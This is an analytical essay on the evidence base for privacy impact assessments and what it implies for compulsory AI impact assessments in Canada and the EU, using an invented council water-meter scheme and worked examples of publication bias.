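# Does the weak evidence on privacy impact assessments predict how well compulsory AI impact assessments will work?

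## Privacy and AI impact assessments, and what would make one effective

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a process for working out how a project will affect people's privacy and reducing the harm, ideally before the project is built. Government departments, hospitals and companies use PIAs for new databases, apps, camera networks and even draft laws. The organisation behind the project usually does the assessment itself or pays a consultant to do it, and the result is a written report with recommendations. A PIA covers more than legal compliance. In its *Guide to undertaking privacy impact assessments*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Australia's privacy regulator, also asks organisations to consider whether the community would accept their plans for personal information.

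Governments have since extended the idea to artificial intelligence. Canada has required impact assessments for automated decision systems in its federal government since 2019, and the European Union will require them from some users of high-risk AI. Both rules are based on the expectation that organisations will build safer systems if they have to write down what could go wrong. Privacy regulators have had the same expectation since the 1990s, so the record of PIAs is the obvious place to look when predicting how well AI impact assessments will work.

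### The steps, in an invented project

Suppose a town council wants to find out sooner when an older person living alone has had a fall. It plans to fit 400 homes with water meters that send a reading every minute. Software will learn each household's habits and alert a volunteer to knock on the door if no tap has run by mid-morning.

The OAIC's *10 steps to undertaking a privacy impact assessment poster* (2021) has ten stages and *How do we do a DPIA?*, from the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has seven, but the substance is much the same. The council begins with a threshold test of whether the project will collect, store, use or disclose personal information. A minute-by-minute record of when a named person washes and cooks is clearly personal information, so the council does a full assessment and notes why.

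Next it describes the data flows. Someone traces a reading from the meter to the supplier's server, through the software and on to the volunteer's phone, and records who can see it at each point and for how long. This work is dull, but it tends to uncover practices that nobody chose. In this case, the supplier keeps readings for five years only because its billing product does.

The council then consults the people affected. The ICO expects an organisation to seek their views unless it has a good reason not to, and to record its reasons if it overrides those views. The residents don't mind a volunteer knowing that they slept late, but several would hate their children to know.

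The team rates each possible harm by how likely it is and how severe it would be. A leak of the readings is unlikely but would be serious, because it would show burglars which homes are empty. Needless knocks on the door are almost certain but mostly a nuisance. Either kind of harm can be a high risk under the ICO's guidance, because a significant chance of very serious harm may be enough, and so may a high probability of minor harm to many people.

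To mitigate the risks, the council could take hourly readings instead of minute-by-minute ones, delete them after thirty days, show volunteers only an address, and let residents opt out. The team rates the risks again with those measures in place, and what remains is the residual risk. A responsible official then signs off. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is a draft form from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators. It lists four possible decisions at this point: abandon the project, consult the regulator, approve it, or approve it on conditions.

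In the last step, review, the council checks after launch that the supplier is deleting the readings, and it reopens the assessment if the scheme changes, for instance if the police ask for access. How much an assessment can change depends on when it starts. The OAIC advises starting early enough to influence the design or, if the effects on privacy are bad enough, to reconsider the project altogether. If the council has already bought 400 minute-by-minute meters, most of those decisions have been made.

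### From environmental statements to the GDPR

Clarke (2009), a privacy consultant who wrote an early history of privacy impact assessments, traces them to two older practices. One was technology assessment, the study of a new technology's likely effects on society, for which the US Congress had its own office from 1972 to 1995. The other was the environmental impact statement, which the United States began to require for major projects in 1970. People affected by big projects grew cynical about these statements, because a law that demanded only a document left many ways for a damaging project to win approval. Environmental assessors responded by focusing less on the document and more on the process around it, including publication, consultation and review, and the privacy field followed. Early writers spoke of a privacy impact "statement", but by the mid-1990s the usual word was "assessment".

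By then privacy commissioners in Canada, New Zealand and Australia, along with a few consultants and academics, were treating PIAs as a method in their own right. As early as June 1998, Ontario required a completed PIA before cabinet would approve a government computing project. According to the US Department of Justice's page *E-Government Act of 2002*, section 208 of that act requires federal agencies to complete a PIA when they develop or buy new information technology that handles identifiable information, or substantially change what they already have. Agencies must generally publish the results, according to *Privacy Impact Assessments*, a page from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau.

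Clarke thought little of American PIAs, and described those at the Department of Homeland Security as "PIAs in name only", closer to a legal checklist than to a study of what a system would do to people. He also argued that requiring an assessment for every project tends to be counter-productive, because it encourages staff to fill in forms without thinking about the issues. Clarke was an expert with firm views on how a PIA should look, and he did not measure results. Still, he raised this concern about compulsory assessment long before anyone applied it to AI.

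Europe went further with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Article 35 obliges an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article names three cases in particular:

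- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public.

Much of what vendors now sell as AI evaluates people automatically, so the DPIA requirement applied to many AI systems before any AI law did. A DPIA must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out the measures planned to address them. The organisation must also ask its data protection officer for advice if it has one, seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", and carry out a review at least when the risk changes.

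Article 36 requires the council to consult the regulator before starting if its scheme would still be high-risk after every safeguard it can find. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more for a complex case. It can pause the deadline while it waits for information, and it may also use its enforcement powers. Neither article requires anyone to publish a DPIA, though the ICO calls publication good practice.

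A DPIA is therefore a PIA that the law requires in certain circumstances and for which it sets minimum content. In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) treat the DPIA as one type of PIA, and the evidence on DPIAs is hard to separate from the evidence on PIAs in general.

### The Canadian and European assessments for AI

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for automated decision systems. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) dates the requirement to April 2019, when the Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, a department answers the questions at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. The score places the system at one of four impact levels,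 which determine the safeguards it needs. Departments must publish the final result.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 27, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems*, requires certain deployers, chiefly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system and to notify a public authority of the results. Lawmakers have postponed this duty, and the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems.

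AI impact assessments are closely related to privacy impact assessments. Canada's questionnaire includes a question about whether the department has completed a PIA, and a European deployer may copy relevant parts of its DPIA into the FRIA. Privacy professionals interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) were already discussing how to build AI impact assessments on top of PIAs.

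### Four things "effective" can mean

People who call an assessment effective may mean any of four things, and the council's scheme can succeed at one and fail at another.

*Uptake* means that organisations do the required assessments, and do them on time. For example, the council might finish its report two months before launch. To find out how common that is, a researcher would need report and launch dates, as well as a list of every project that should have had an assessment. That list can't be compiled from completed reports alone, because they leave out the projects that skipped the assessment.

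*Quality* means that the assessment is complete, accurate and candid about the risks to the people affected. The council's punctual report could be worthless by this measure if, for example, an official copied the data flows from the supplier's brochure, which leaves out a subcontractor abroad that receives every reading. A reviewer with a checklist would see that the section on data flows was filled in and might give it full marks. Only someone who compared the report with the system, by questioning the engineers or inspecting the traffic, would find the omission. Scores based on the text alone can show that a report is incomplete but are a poor guide to whether it is accurate.

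*Influence* means that the assessment changes, delays or stops the system. Even an excellent report can fail to do this. The council's report might explain that minute-by-minute readings reveal when a home is empty and recommend hourly ones. The head of social care might agree, but the system could still go ahead unchanged because the council had already signed the meter contract. To detect influence, researchers need dated versions of the design from before and after the assessment, and minutes or interviews that link the change to the report. Researchers should also count abandoned projects, which are easy to miss because a council has little reason to publish an assessment of something it never built.

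*Outcome* means that people suffer less harm than they would have without the assessment. An assessment can influence a system without achieving this. If the council does switch to hourly readings, burglars learn less from a leak, but the software takes longer to detect that something is wrong, and a woman who has fallen in her kitchen waits an extra hour on the floor. The assessment report can't show whether the residents are better off overall. That requires records of what happened to them (falls, waiting times, break-ins, complaints) and something to compare those records with.

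### What would have happened anyway

That something is the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same system without the assessment. Nobody can observe it directly. Suppose the council adopts hourly readings after its PIA, but the supplier was already about to make the same change for all its customers because hourly meters need new batteries less often. The PIA then made no difference to the readings, though anyone reading the file would conclude that it had.

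Researchers can also underestimate an assessment's influence. An engineer who knows that an assessment is coming may leave minute-by-minute readings out of the first design to avoid an argument. The assessors then find nothing to fix, and a researcher who counts recommendations would score the assessment as having no influence, even though the engineer left the readings out because of it.

The usual way to test whether assessments protect people is to compare cases with and without them, but each form of comparison has a weakness. If towns that assessed their schemes did better than towns that didn't, the reason might be their suppliers, because a council that assesses carefully probably also chooses its suppliers carefully. A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing at random which councils must do an assessment, but a regulator who believes in assessments may not want to exempt anyone.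 Comparison is harder still when the law requires an assessment for every high-risk system, because the systems without one are then either low-risk or run by organisations that ignored the law, and neither group makes a fair comparison.

Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether an assessment reduced harm. Suppose burglars normally break into one home in a hundred each year, so the council would expect about four break-ins among its 400 homes, and it counts two, half the expected number, in the first year after the assessment. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce two or fewer break-ins in roughly one year out of four. Serious harms are rare in any single project, so evidence on outcomes has to come from many projects that all record harm in the same way.

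### Two questions in one

The question of whether the weak evidence on PIAs predicts how well compulsory AI assessments will work has two parts. The first is whether AI assessments will work about as well, or as badly, as PIAs have, and the second is whether anyone will be able to tell how well they work.

Iwaya and colleagues found a shortage of evidence on whether PIAs are effective in practice, and two years later Wairimu and colleagues still described robust evidence of tangible benefits as scarce. PIAs may have spared many people harm that nobody measured, or they may have spared nobody. The shortage is equally compatible with both, so by itself it predicts very little about how well AI impact assessments will work. A forecast has to rest on whatever researchers have established about the uptake, quality, influence and outcomes of PIAs, and on reasons to think that the same pressures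 act on the people who assess AI systems.

To tell whether compulsory AI impact assessments work, researchers will need a register of the systems that require one, dated versions of each report, outside access to the reports, and some count of the harm. The privacy record may be a better guide to whether AI assessments can be evaluated than to how well they will work. If the AI rules omit the same records as the privacy rules did, researchers will have the same trouble evaluating them, however well or badly the assessments perform.

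## What systematic reviews find about the research on privacy impact assessments

Iwaya and colleagues based their 2024 account of the shortage of evidence on a scoping review, which systematically maps the research on a question without pooling the results into one estimate. Before starting, they looked for earlier reviews of how PIAs work in practice and found none. A scoping review can't show how well PIAs work, but it can show what kinds of studies researchers have done and how carefully they did them, and therefore how far a forecast about AI assessments can rely on those studies.

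### How the reviewers arrived at 45 studies

On 1 November 2023 the team searched four databases (Scopus, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library) for the phrases "privacy impact assessment" and "data protection impact assessment", with no limit on date or type of publication. The search produced 746 records. Two reviewers, who could not see each other's decisions, narrowed these to 60, and then to 42 after reading the full texts. The team then added two studies that cited the chosen ones and one from their reference lists.

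The review included only publications about the use of PIAs in real settings. The team left out papers that tried a method only on a hypothetical case, and this rule would also exclude a laboratory experiment with an invented project. The team kept opinion pieces and first-hand accounts because scoping reviews are meant to be broad.

The search probably missed some useful evidence. The team chose the four databases for their relevance to computer science, and two of them are computing libraries. The team also searched OpenGrey, a database of literature published outside journals, and found nothing relevant. A government auditor's report on a department's PIAs would probably be on the auditor's own website, where a search like this would miss it.

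In 30 of the 45 studies, the researchers gathered and analysed their own data. The other 15 include company accounts of in-house procedures, such as those from Siemens and Vodafone, and chapters by practitioners and regulators. Thirteen of the 45 are book chapters, and the team considers their findings open to question because the chapters were not formally peer reviewed.

Some of the percentages in the review are wrong. Iwaya and colleagues give the 13 book chapters as 32.5% of the 45 studies, but the correct figure is 28.9%. They also give four surveys as 10% and six studies of less-researched countries as 15%. All three percentages would be correct for a total of 40, so they may date from an earlier draft. The error does not affect the conclusions, but the counts are safer to use than the percentages.

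### The missing designs

Twenty-eight of the 30 primary studies used qualitative methods such as interviews and focus groups, and four used surveys (two used both). Thirteen of the 28 were case studies, in which researchers look closely at one assessment or a few. None of the 30 was a controlled study, a cohort study or a randomised trial, all of which Iwaya and colleagues rank above case studies and expert opinion as evidence.

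In a cohort study of schemes like the council's water meters, researchers would follow a few hundred towns for several years, some with an assessment and some without, and record leaks, complaints and late rescues in all of them. In a randomised trial, they would randomly choose which towns did the assessment. A smaller controlled study might give two groups of officials the same plans, have only one group follow a PIA procedure, and compare the resulting designs. A typical case study has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the assessment.

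Case studies can reveal details that statistics would not. For example, a researcher who sits in on an assessment may see an engineer delete a data field because a colleague questioned it. But the researcher can't tell from one project whether this happens in most assessments or in one out of fifty.

The GDPR's DPIA requirement took effect across the whole EU on a single day, which gave researchers an unusual opportunity to do better by comparing similar projects from just before and just after. None of the 30 primary studies makes this comparison. It would have been imperfect, because the rest of the GDPR took effect on the same day.

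Researchers also know less about compulsory assessment than the publication dates suggest. Twenty-eight of the 45 studies appeared after 2017. But in 2026 Wairimu and colleagues listed nine interview-based studies, all of them also in the scoping review, and found that only three had begun to deal with the effects of the GDPR. One of those three used focus groups held four months before the regulation took effect, and another covers a single medical device organisation.

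### Scoring the qualitative studies

The team also carried out a critical appraisal, scoring studies against checklists of sound method from the Center for Evidence-Based Management. One reviewer did the scoring, and the rest of the group checked it. Iwaya and colleagues report the answers for each study, and the totals for the 28 qualitative studies are as follows.

| Checklist item | Studies marked "yes", out of 28 |
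|---|---|
| Clearly focused question | 28 |
| Suitable research method | 25 |
| Context clearly described | 27 |
| Data collection clearly described | 10 |
| Data open to inspection by others | 2 |
| Reliable analysis, with quality control | 5 |
| Analysis repeated by more than one researcher | 3 |
| Credible results | 27 |
| Conclusions justified by the results | 26 |
| Findings transferable to other settings | 28 |

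The weak scores are all in the middle of the table, on the items about how the researchers got from the people they studied to their findings. Only ten studies describe the data collection clearly. In the other 18, readers often can't find out how many people took part, how long the interviews lasted or what the questions were. Those 18 also failed the next three items, on inspection, analysis and repetition.

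Interview material is open to interpretation. If a privacy officer says the PIA "was useful to have on file", one researcher might record that as a benefit and another as a sign that nobody read the report. Two people who analyse the transcripts separately and then compare notes will notice the disagreement. In 25 of the 28 studies, the reviewer found no sign that anyone had done this.

The low score for open data is more understandable because, as Iwaya and colleagues acknowledge, researchers who promise anonymity usually can't release their transcripts. They should still publish their questions, though. Of the nine interview-based studies that Wairimu and colleagues listed, four had no interview guide and three were unclear about the number of participants.

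Oddly, the reviewer rated the results of 27 studies as credible, including 17 of the 18 that failed all four items on data collection and analysis.

Part of the explanation is that the checklist does not separate poor research from poor description. A "no" for data collection may mean only that the paper describes it too briefly. The checklist allows the answer "cannot tell", but the reviewer never used it in this table, so a team that did careful interviews and described them in one sentence got the same mark as a careless team.

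The credibility item also requires a different kind of judgement, because it combines whether the results are believable with whether they are relevant to practice. Someone who works on privacy will readily believe a paper reporting that PIAs often start too late, because they have heard the same from colleagues. The finding may well be true, but if they believe it because it sounds right, the study has added little.

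The transferability criterion was even easier to meet. The team counted findings as transferable if readers could compare them with their own experience and infer that similar results were possible elsewhere. All 28 studies met it, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The reviewer passed even a study on healthcare systems just after rejecting both its results and its conclusions.

Iwaya and colleagues acknowledge that the poor descriptions could compromise the credibility of the results. The four items in the middle of the table deserve more weight in a forecast than the three at the bottom, because anyone can check whether a paper gives the number of interviews, while a judgment of credibility depends heavily on the reader.

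A second, independent scorer would probably have changed some of the marks. In their text, Iwaya and colleagues credit only one study with a repeated analysis, which used a Delphi panel, where experts answer in rounds until they agree. In the review's table, they credit three, and Iwaya or Alaqra, the review's first two authors, is the lead author of each of the other two. The reviewer also failed a Dutch study on its description of data collection, but Wairimu and colleagues, who include Iwaya and Alaqra, later recorded that it had 14 participants and an interview guide. The study may have lacked some other detail, such as how the researchers recorded the interviews. Correcting a few marks like these would still leave most of the 28 studies without an adequate account of their data or their analysis.

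### Four surveys

A "yes" indicates a weakness on two of the twelve items in the checklist for surveys. One is whether the way people were recruited could have biased the sample, and the other is whether the researchers overlooked confounding factors (other differences between respondents that might explain the results). All four surveys got a "yes" on both.

Three of the four also failed the items on representative sampling, sample size, response rate and reliable questions. Most of the researchers had used convenience samples, made up of whoever they could easily reach. Only one survey included a test of statistical significance, and none gave a confidence interval, the range within which the true figure plausibly lies.

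That range can be very wide. Wairimu and colleagues report that one of the surveys, on smart cities in Belgium, had 18 respondents. If nine of 18 people say that PIAs improve their projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 74%, even if the researchers picked the 18 at random. A survey of British organisations had 148 respondents, which would narrow the range considerably, but a larger sample does not correct for bias in who chose to answer.

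Iwaya and colleagues think only one of the four surveys, published by Wright and Wadhwa in 2013, has results that apply to other organisations. Wright and Wadhwa sent questions to the data protection authorities of all 27 countries then in the EU, and 17 (63%) replied. Iwaya and colleagues consider this sample representative.

Even so, the sample represents only regulators, not the companies and public bodies that carry out assessments, let alone the people whose data they hold. The ten authorities that didn't reply may also have been the least interested in PIAs. Most of the questions invited opinions in free text, and the authorities answered them about five years before the GDPR made DPIAs compulsory. The survey with the best sample is therefore a good guide to what European regulators thought of PIAs in the early 2010s, but it didn't measure the effects of PIAs.

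### Thirteen positive themes and seventeen negative ones

Iwaya and colleagues also sorted what the 45 studies report about PIAs into 13 positive and 17 negative themes. They extracted and labelled relevant passages, grouped the labels into themes and numbered the themes by how many studies mentioned them. The totals depend on how broadly the team defined each theme, and broader themes could have produced five of each, so the larger number of negative themes is not evidence against PIAs.

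The team numbered the themes by how often authors raise them and warns against treating the order as a ranking of importance. A theme might come up often because the problem is common, because it is rare but memorable, or because later authors repeat earlier ones. Positive themes appear in 43 of the studies and negative themes in 39, so at least 37 studies contain both.

Several of the positive themes are not benefits. The second most frequent theme is a set of recommendations, such as starting early and keeping the assessors independent. The third is the protection of individuals from harm. As the team summarises them, the passages behind this theme describe how assessors identified threats, chose safeguards and made colleagues justify the data they wanted to collect, but these steps in an assessment do not measure harm.

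The claim that PIAs are worth their cost has a similar weakness. Under the theme of cost reduction, Iwaya and colleagues report that experts mostly agree the benefits of a PIA far outweigh its costs. They cite a chapter about PIAs at Nokia and the survey of regulators. Expert agreement is some evidence for the claim, but it can't replace financial records.

Two of the negative themes have opposite implications for compulsory assessment, the issue that matters most for the new AI rules. One is the lack of a legal requirement, since institutions often skip PIAs when the law lets them. The other is perfunctory PIAs, which organisations complete out of duty and then set aside. The team links these to outside mandates, citing a study of US agencies by Bamberger and Mulligan. A legal duty might both raise uptake and lower average quality. The theme counts can't show how large either effect is,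 or which outweighs the other.

The themes are more useful as a list of things to investigate, such as assessments that start after the main design decisions, consultants who depend on the client for their next contract, and recommendations that nobody follows up. Each could just as easily happen with an AI assessment, and a researcher with access to dated documents could check for it.

### The four gaps

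Iwaya and colleagues conclude that the research has four gaps. The first, which they call an evidence gap, is that studies reach contradictory results on whether PIAs have proved effective, whether they should be compulsory, how to make them simpler without losing rigour, and whether a truly independent assessment is feasible.

Hardly anyone has produced results on PIAs that could conflict, so "contradictory results" overstates the evidence. Two studies contradict each other if they measure the same thing and get different answers, as when one finds fewer data leaks after PIAs and the other finds more. The works that Iwaya and colleagues cite as disputing the effectiveness of PIAs point instead to how little evidence there is that PIAs achieve their goals. Whether PIAs should be compulsory is also partly a question of values, so measurements alone can't settle it.

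The methodological gap is a lack of study designs that can test PIAs rigorously, along with the weak data collection and analysis found in the appraisal. The empirical gap is a shortage of real-world tests. Eight of the 45 studies introduced a new PIA method or framework, but Iwaya and colleagues identify only four that also evaluated theirs in practice. The problem extends beyond PIAs. In *Privacy Engineering*, Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026) reviewed 90 studies from that wider field and found little long-term reporting on whether privacy measures work in operation.

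The population gap is that the research relies too heavily on rich Western countries, mainly in Europe and North America. The team found only six studies of populations elsewhere, including in Brazil, Indonesia and Japan. This gap matters less than the others for a forecast about Canada and the EU, which are also rich and Western, but coverage of Western countries is uneven too. Twelve of the 45 studies came from the United Kingdom. Only two titles mention Canada, which has the longest-running compulsory AI assessment, and both are chapters from a 2012 book that the team did not count as primary research.

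### Tested methods and the ones organisations use

Tests of PIA methods themselves might help fill these gaps. If researchers have shown that a particular method reliably finds privacy risks, organisations that follow it should find them too. For their 2024 systematic review, *On the Evaluation of Privacy Impact Assessment and Privacy Risk Assessment Methodologies*, Wairimu, Iwaya and colleagues looked for such tests. They included methods for complete PIAs and methods for privacy risk assessment alone, the step in which assessors work out what could go wrong and how serious it would be.

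Systematic reviews have found that researchers rarely evaluate how the methods perform in practice, and that most methods have had only limited validation. Most of the validation evidence concerns risk assessment methods. Complete PIAs were the most common type of method evaluated, and researchers usually evaluated them through case studies. So the evidence on tested methods also comes largely from case studies without a comparison group.

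Wairimu and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic that organisations could easily adopt the evaluated methods, because there is evidence of their use in practice. But few organisations seem to have done so. Iwaya and colleagues note that practitioners seldom use methods developed in research, and more recent survey evidence supports this.

Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, surveyed 29 people who had taken part in DPIAs. When asked which tools their organisations used, 55% of respondents named one the organisation had developed itself, and another 10% had built their own template from an existing template or guideline. Only 17% used a ready-made template unchanged. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited through professional networks and social media, so respondents probably take more interest in data protection than the average employee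 and, if anything, know more about formal methods.

This is why validating a method may reveal little about ordinary practice. Suppose a university team tests a procedure on a hospital database and finds nine out of ten known risks. The result applies to that procedure when it is used by people who understand it. The council with the water meters has never heard of it and uses a form that a former colleague adapted from another town's website. Nobody has tested that form, and the university's result doesn't show how well it works.

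Even if the council adopted the tested procedure, it might get a worse result. Iwaya and colleagues point out that people can misuse a thorough method if they lack knowledge of privacy or treat it as a formality. A test with motivated researchers shows roughly the best the method can achieve. It also gives more evidence about the quality of an assessment than about its influence.

Tests could match practice more closely for some AI assessments. Canadian federal departments all use the same Algorithmic Impact Assessment, so a test of that questionnaire would examine the form that officials fill in. Researchers would still have to test it with ordinary officials who have their usual time and knowledge.

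## What the published record leaves out

A review can only cover assessments and findings that have been made public, and reporting bias arises when some are more likely than others to be released. If organisations mostly release the assessments that went well, PIAs will seem to change more projects than they do, and forecasts for AI assessments based on them will be too optimistic. If outsiders mostly investigate disasters, the forecasts will be too pessimistic.

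### Reports that stay inside the organisation

Most organisations do not publish their PIAs. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, two of the 29 respondents (7%) said that their organisation makes its DPIA results public, and twelve (41%) said that it shares them with outsiders on request. Both respondents who reported publication worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, while eleven of the 29 worked for smaller ones. Sharing on request also limits access, because people have to know that an assessment exists before they can ask for it.

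Wairimu and colleagues found slightly more publication than was reported in the survey. Of the 21 privacy professionals who discussed outside release with them, five publish DPIA reports and ten said the reports stay private. With samples this small, the difference could be chance.

Published reports may be a biased sample because organisations choose which ones to release. If they released seven in every hundred at random, the sample would be small but fair. A few of the interviewees favour publication because it shows customers that a company is open, which gives companies a reason to publish reports that reflect well on them.

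Abandoned projects are even less likely to appear in public records. Two of the interviewees said they stop or block a project when the risks are too high, but Wairimu and colleagues do not report how many such projects there were.

Other projects never get a full assessment. In the survey, 45% of respondents said that about a quarter of the processes they screen go on to a complete DPIA. The other processes leave at most a threshold form. Many were probably harmless, but the missing reports may hide both failures, where an official filled in the form wrongly, and successes, where a designer removed sensitive data to stay below the threshold.

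### Authors who write about their own work

Much of what outsiders know about PIAs in companies comes from the people who ran them. *Privacy Impact Assessment*, a 2012 book edited by Wright and De Hert, has chapters on Nokia by Bräutigam, on Siemens by Thoma and on Vodafone by Deadman and Chandler. All 15 people Bräutigam interviewed for the Nokia chapter were the company's own privacy experts, so the sample would have excluded any product manager who thought the PIA was a waste of time.

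These authors do mention problems. Bräutigam wrote about missing documentation and the difficulty of following up recommendations, and Thoma listed the reasons colleagues gave for not starting a PIA, such as delay and cost. But a privacy officer who describes such obstacles is also making a case for more staff and management support. The same person would find it harder to write that a well-funded PIA had made no difference, and a company whose whole programme had failed would be unlikely to offer a chapter about it.

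Researchers who test their own methods have a similar interest in the result. Four studies in the scoping review introduced a method and evaluated it in practice, and in all four the inventors did the evaluation. Inventors choose the test case, know what each question is supposed to mean and can revise the form until it works. They can do all this honestly, and someone has to run the first test, but a method that fails its first trial may never be published. Friedewald and colleagues tested their own framework and reported that the people in charge often knew too little about their own data processing. That finding is useful, but it is also easier for an inventor to report than a fault in the framework.

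The survey of European regulators shares this weakness, because Wright and Wadhwa introduced their own PIA framework in the same publication. That year they also worked on *Privacy impact assessment and risk management* (Wright, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2013), a report for which the ICO paid their consultancy. The ICO was not a neutral sponsor, because it had its own PIA guidance to promote. The report's five authors also published the 2014 survey of British organisations.

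Altogether, 14 of the 45 studies in the review were written by Wright or Wadhwa or appeared in the book that Wright co-edited. This small group also published criticism. One chapter in the book is subtitled "Great potential not often realised", and Wadhwa wrote a sceptical review of published PIAs. Even so, 14 publications from one group are weaker support for a shared conclusion than 14 from unconnected teams.

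The reviewers also had a stake in the results, because four of the 45 studies they scored were their own, with Iwaya or Alaqra as lead author.

### Interviews within a small profession

Wairimu and colleagues found their 26 interviewees through their own professional contacts and by asking those people for further names (snowball sampling). They accepted only people who had conducted, overseen, audited or advised on PIAs. This makes sense for a study of how professionals work, but it leaves out organisations that ignore the requirement and have nobody to interview, as well as the engineers and managers who receive the recommendations.

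Wairimu and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, which could have made the findings either more or less favorable to privacy assessments. People who have spent years on these assessments probably believe in them, but they also see colleagues ignore the recommendations. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on what participants told them and that the sample is not representative, but they do not discuss how their recruitment might have affected the answers.

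Some people may also have taken part in both the interviews and the survey. Wairimu and colleagues held their interviews between February and April 2025, and Hansen and colleagues collected their survey responses in March and on 1 April. Both teams recruited through professional networks. All three researchers on the interview study work at Karlstad University in Sweden, as does Jensen, one of the four researchers on the survey. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether the participants overlap. Where the two studies agree, their agreement may partly reflect the same people's opinions counted twice.

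### Why the usual tests can't find the gap

Iwaya and colleagues found nothing relevant in OpenGrey, but according to GreyNet International's *OpenGrey Database* page, OpenGrey was due to close and become an archive on 1 December 2020, almost three years before their search. The archive therefore missed more than half of the period between the GDPR taking effect and the search, so the empty result shows very little about how much auditors, consultants and campaign groups have published outside journals.

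Older work can also disappear. The team found four more studies in the reference lists of the ones it had chosen, but could include only one. It could not find two of the others in any database, and even the researchers who wrote the fourth could not locate its full text.

Iwaya and colleagues discuss three threats to the validity of their scoping review (ScR): flaws in the plan, relevant papers that the search missed, and bias in how they summarised the results. They call the third "Potential Bias in ScR Reporting", but the text under that heading is about mistakes the team itself might have made. They do not discuss studies or assessments that never became public in this section, even though they list poor public reporting among the negative aspects of privacy impact assessments.

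In medicine, reviewers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot. The plot uses each study's effect size, which measures how much difference a treatment made, and its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the result. For PIAs, the effect size might be the difference in privacy complaints per 1,000 residents between towns with and without an assessment. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a study of 400 towns would have about half the standard error of a study of 100.

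The reviewers then plot each study as a dot, with the size of the effect along the bottom and the most precise studies at the top. Large studies cluster around the average and small ones scatter widely on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If one side of the wide end is empty, small studies with disappointing results may be missing, although small studies can also differ from large ones for other reasons.

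Nobody can draw a funnel plot for PIAs, because interviews and case studies do not produce an effect size and none of the four surveys compared projects with and without an assessment. Even if researchers had twenty good comparisons, they could use the plot to detect missing studies but might not be able to detect missing assessments. If all twenty teams had used the reports that organisations chose to publish, the same bias would shift every dot in the same direction, and the funnel could still look symmetrical.

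### An invented example

In this invented example, organisations carry out 100 assessments. Ten stop a project, 30 change one and 60 change nothing, so the true share that influence a project is 40%.

| Effect of the assessment | All assessments | Public when organisations choose | Public when scandals decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the project | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed the project | 30 | 15 | 3 |
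| Changed nothing | 60 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 21 |
| Share with influence | 40% | 56% | 14% |

When organisations choose which assessments to publish, they publish none of those that stopped a project, half of those that changed one and a fifth of those that changed nothing. Readers therefore see influence in 15 of 27 published reports (56%), when the true figure is 40 of 100. They overestimate how often assessments matter and miss the ten cases where they mattered most, by stopping a project.

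Suppose instead that reports come out only when a journalist or an auditor investigates after something has gone wrong, which happens to 10% of the assessments that changed a project and 30% of those that changed nothing. Readers then see influence in 3 of 21 reports, or 14%, though the 100 assessments are the same as before.

The size of the error depends on how the publication rates compare:

*odds of influence among public reports = true odds × (publication rate with influence ÷ publication rate without)*

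Suppose 40 of 100 assessments are influential. When organisations choose which to publish, they release 15 of the 40 influential ones (37.5%) and 12 of the 60 others (20%). Influential assessments are then published almost twice as often, so they make up 15 of the 27 public reports, or 56%. When scandals determine which are published, the rates are 7.5% and 30%, and influential assessments make up only 3 of 21 reports, or 14%. Collecting more reports does not correct these errors if publication habits stay the same. If organisations chose from 1,000 assessments, 150 of the 270 published reports would be influential, which is still 56%.

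Of the 27 reports, 15 show influence. If assessments with influence are up to four times as likely to become public as those without, or up to four times less likely, the true share with influence could be anywhere from 24% to 83%.

Companies' chapters about their own privacy impact assessments (PIAs), and tests of PIA methods by the people who invented them, probably make PIAs look better than they are. PIAs also look worse than they are because projects dropped after a PIA go unreported while scandals get attention. Nobody has measured how often good and bad results are published, so a forecaster can't correct for the bias or even be sure of its overall direction.

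### The argument over confidentiality

Publishing every report would remove much of the bias, but organisations have reasons to refuse. Iwaya and colleagues take two from Easton's *Analysing the role of Privacy Impact Assessments in technological development* (2017), a paper on crisis-management technology. One is that a report may reveal sensitive details about data and systems. The other is that people will criticise their own work less freely if the public can read what they say.

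During the council's assessment, an engineer might admit to the assessor that all the volunteers share one password. If the report is going on the council's website, the engineer may not mention it, and then nobody fixes it. If the engineer does mention it and the council publishes the report before fixing the problem, a burglar could use the information. One professional interviewed by Wairimu and colleagues worried that too much information would help attackers, and also said that projects sometimes go ahead while the safeguards are still being put in place.

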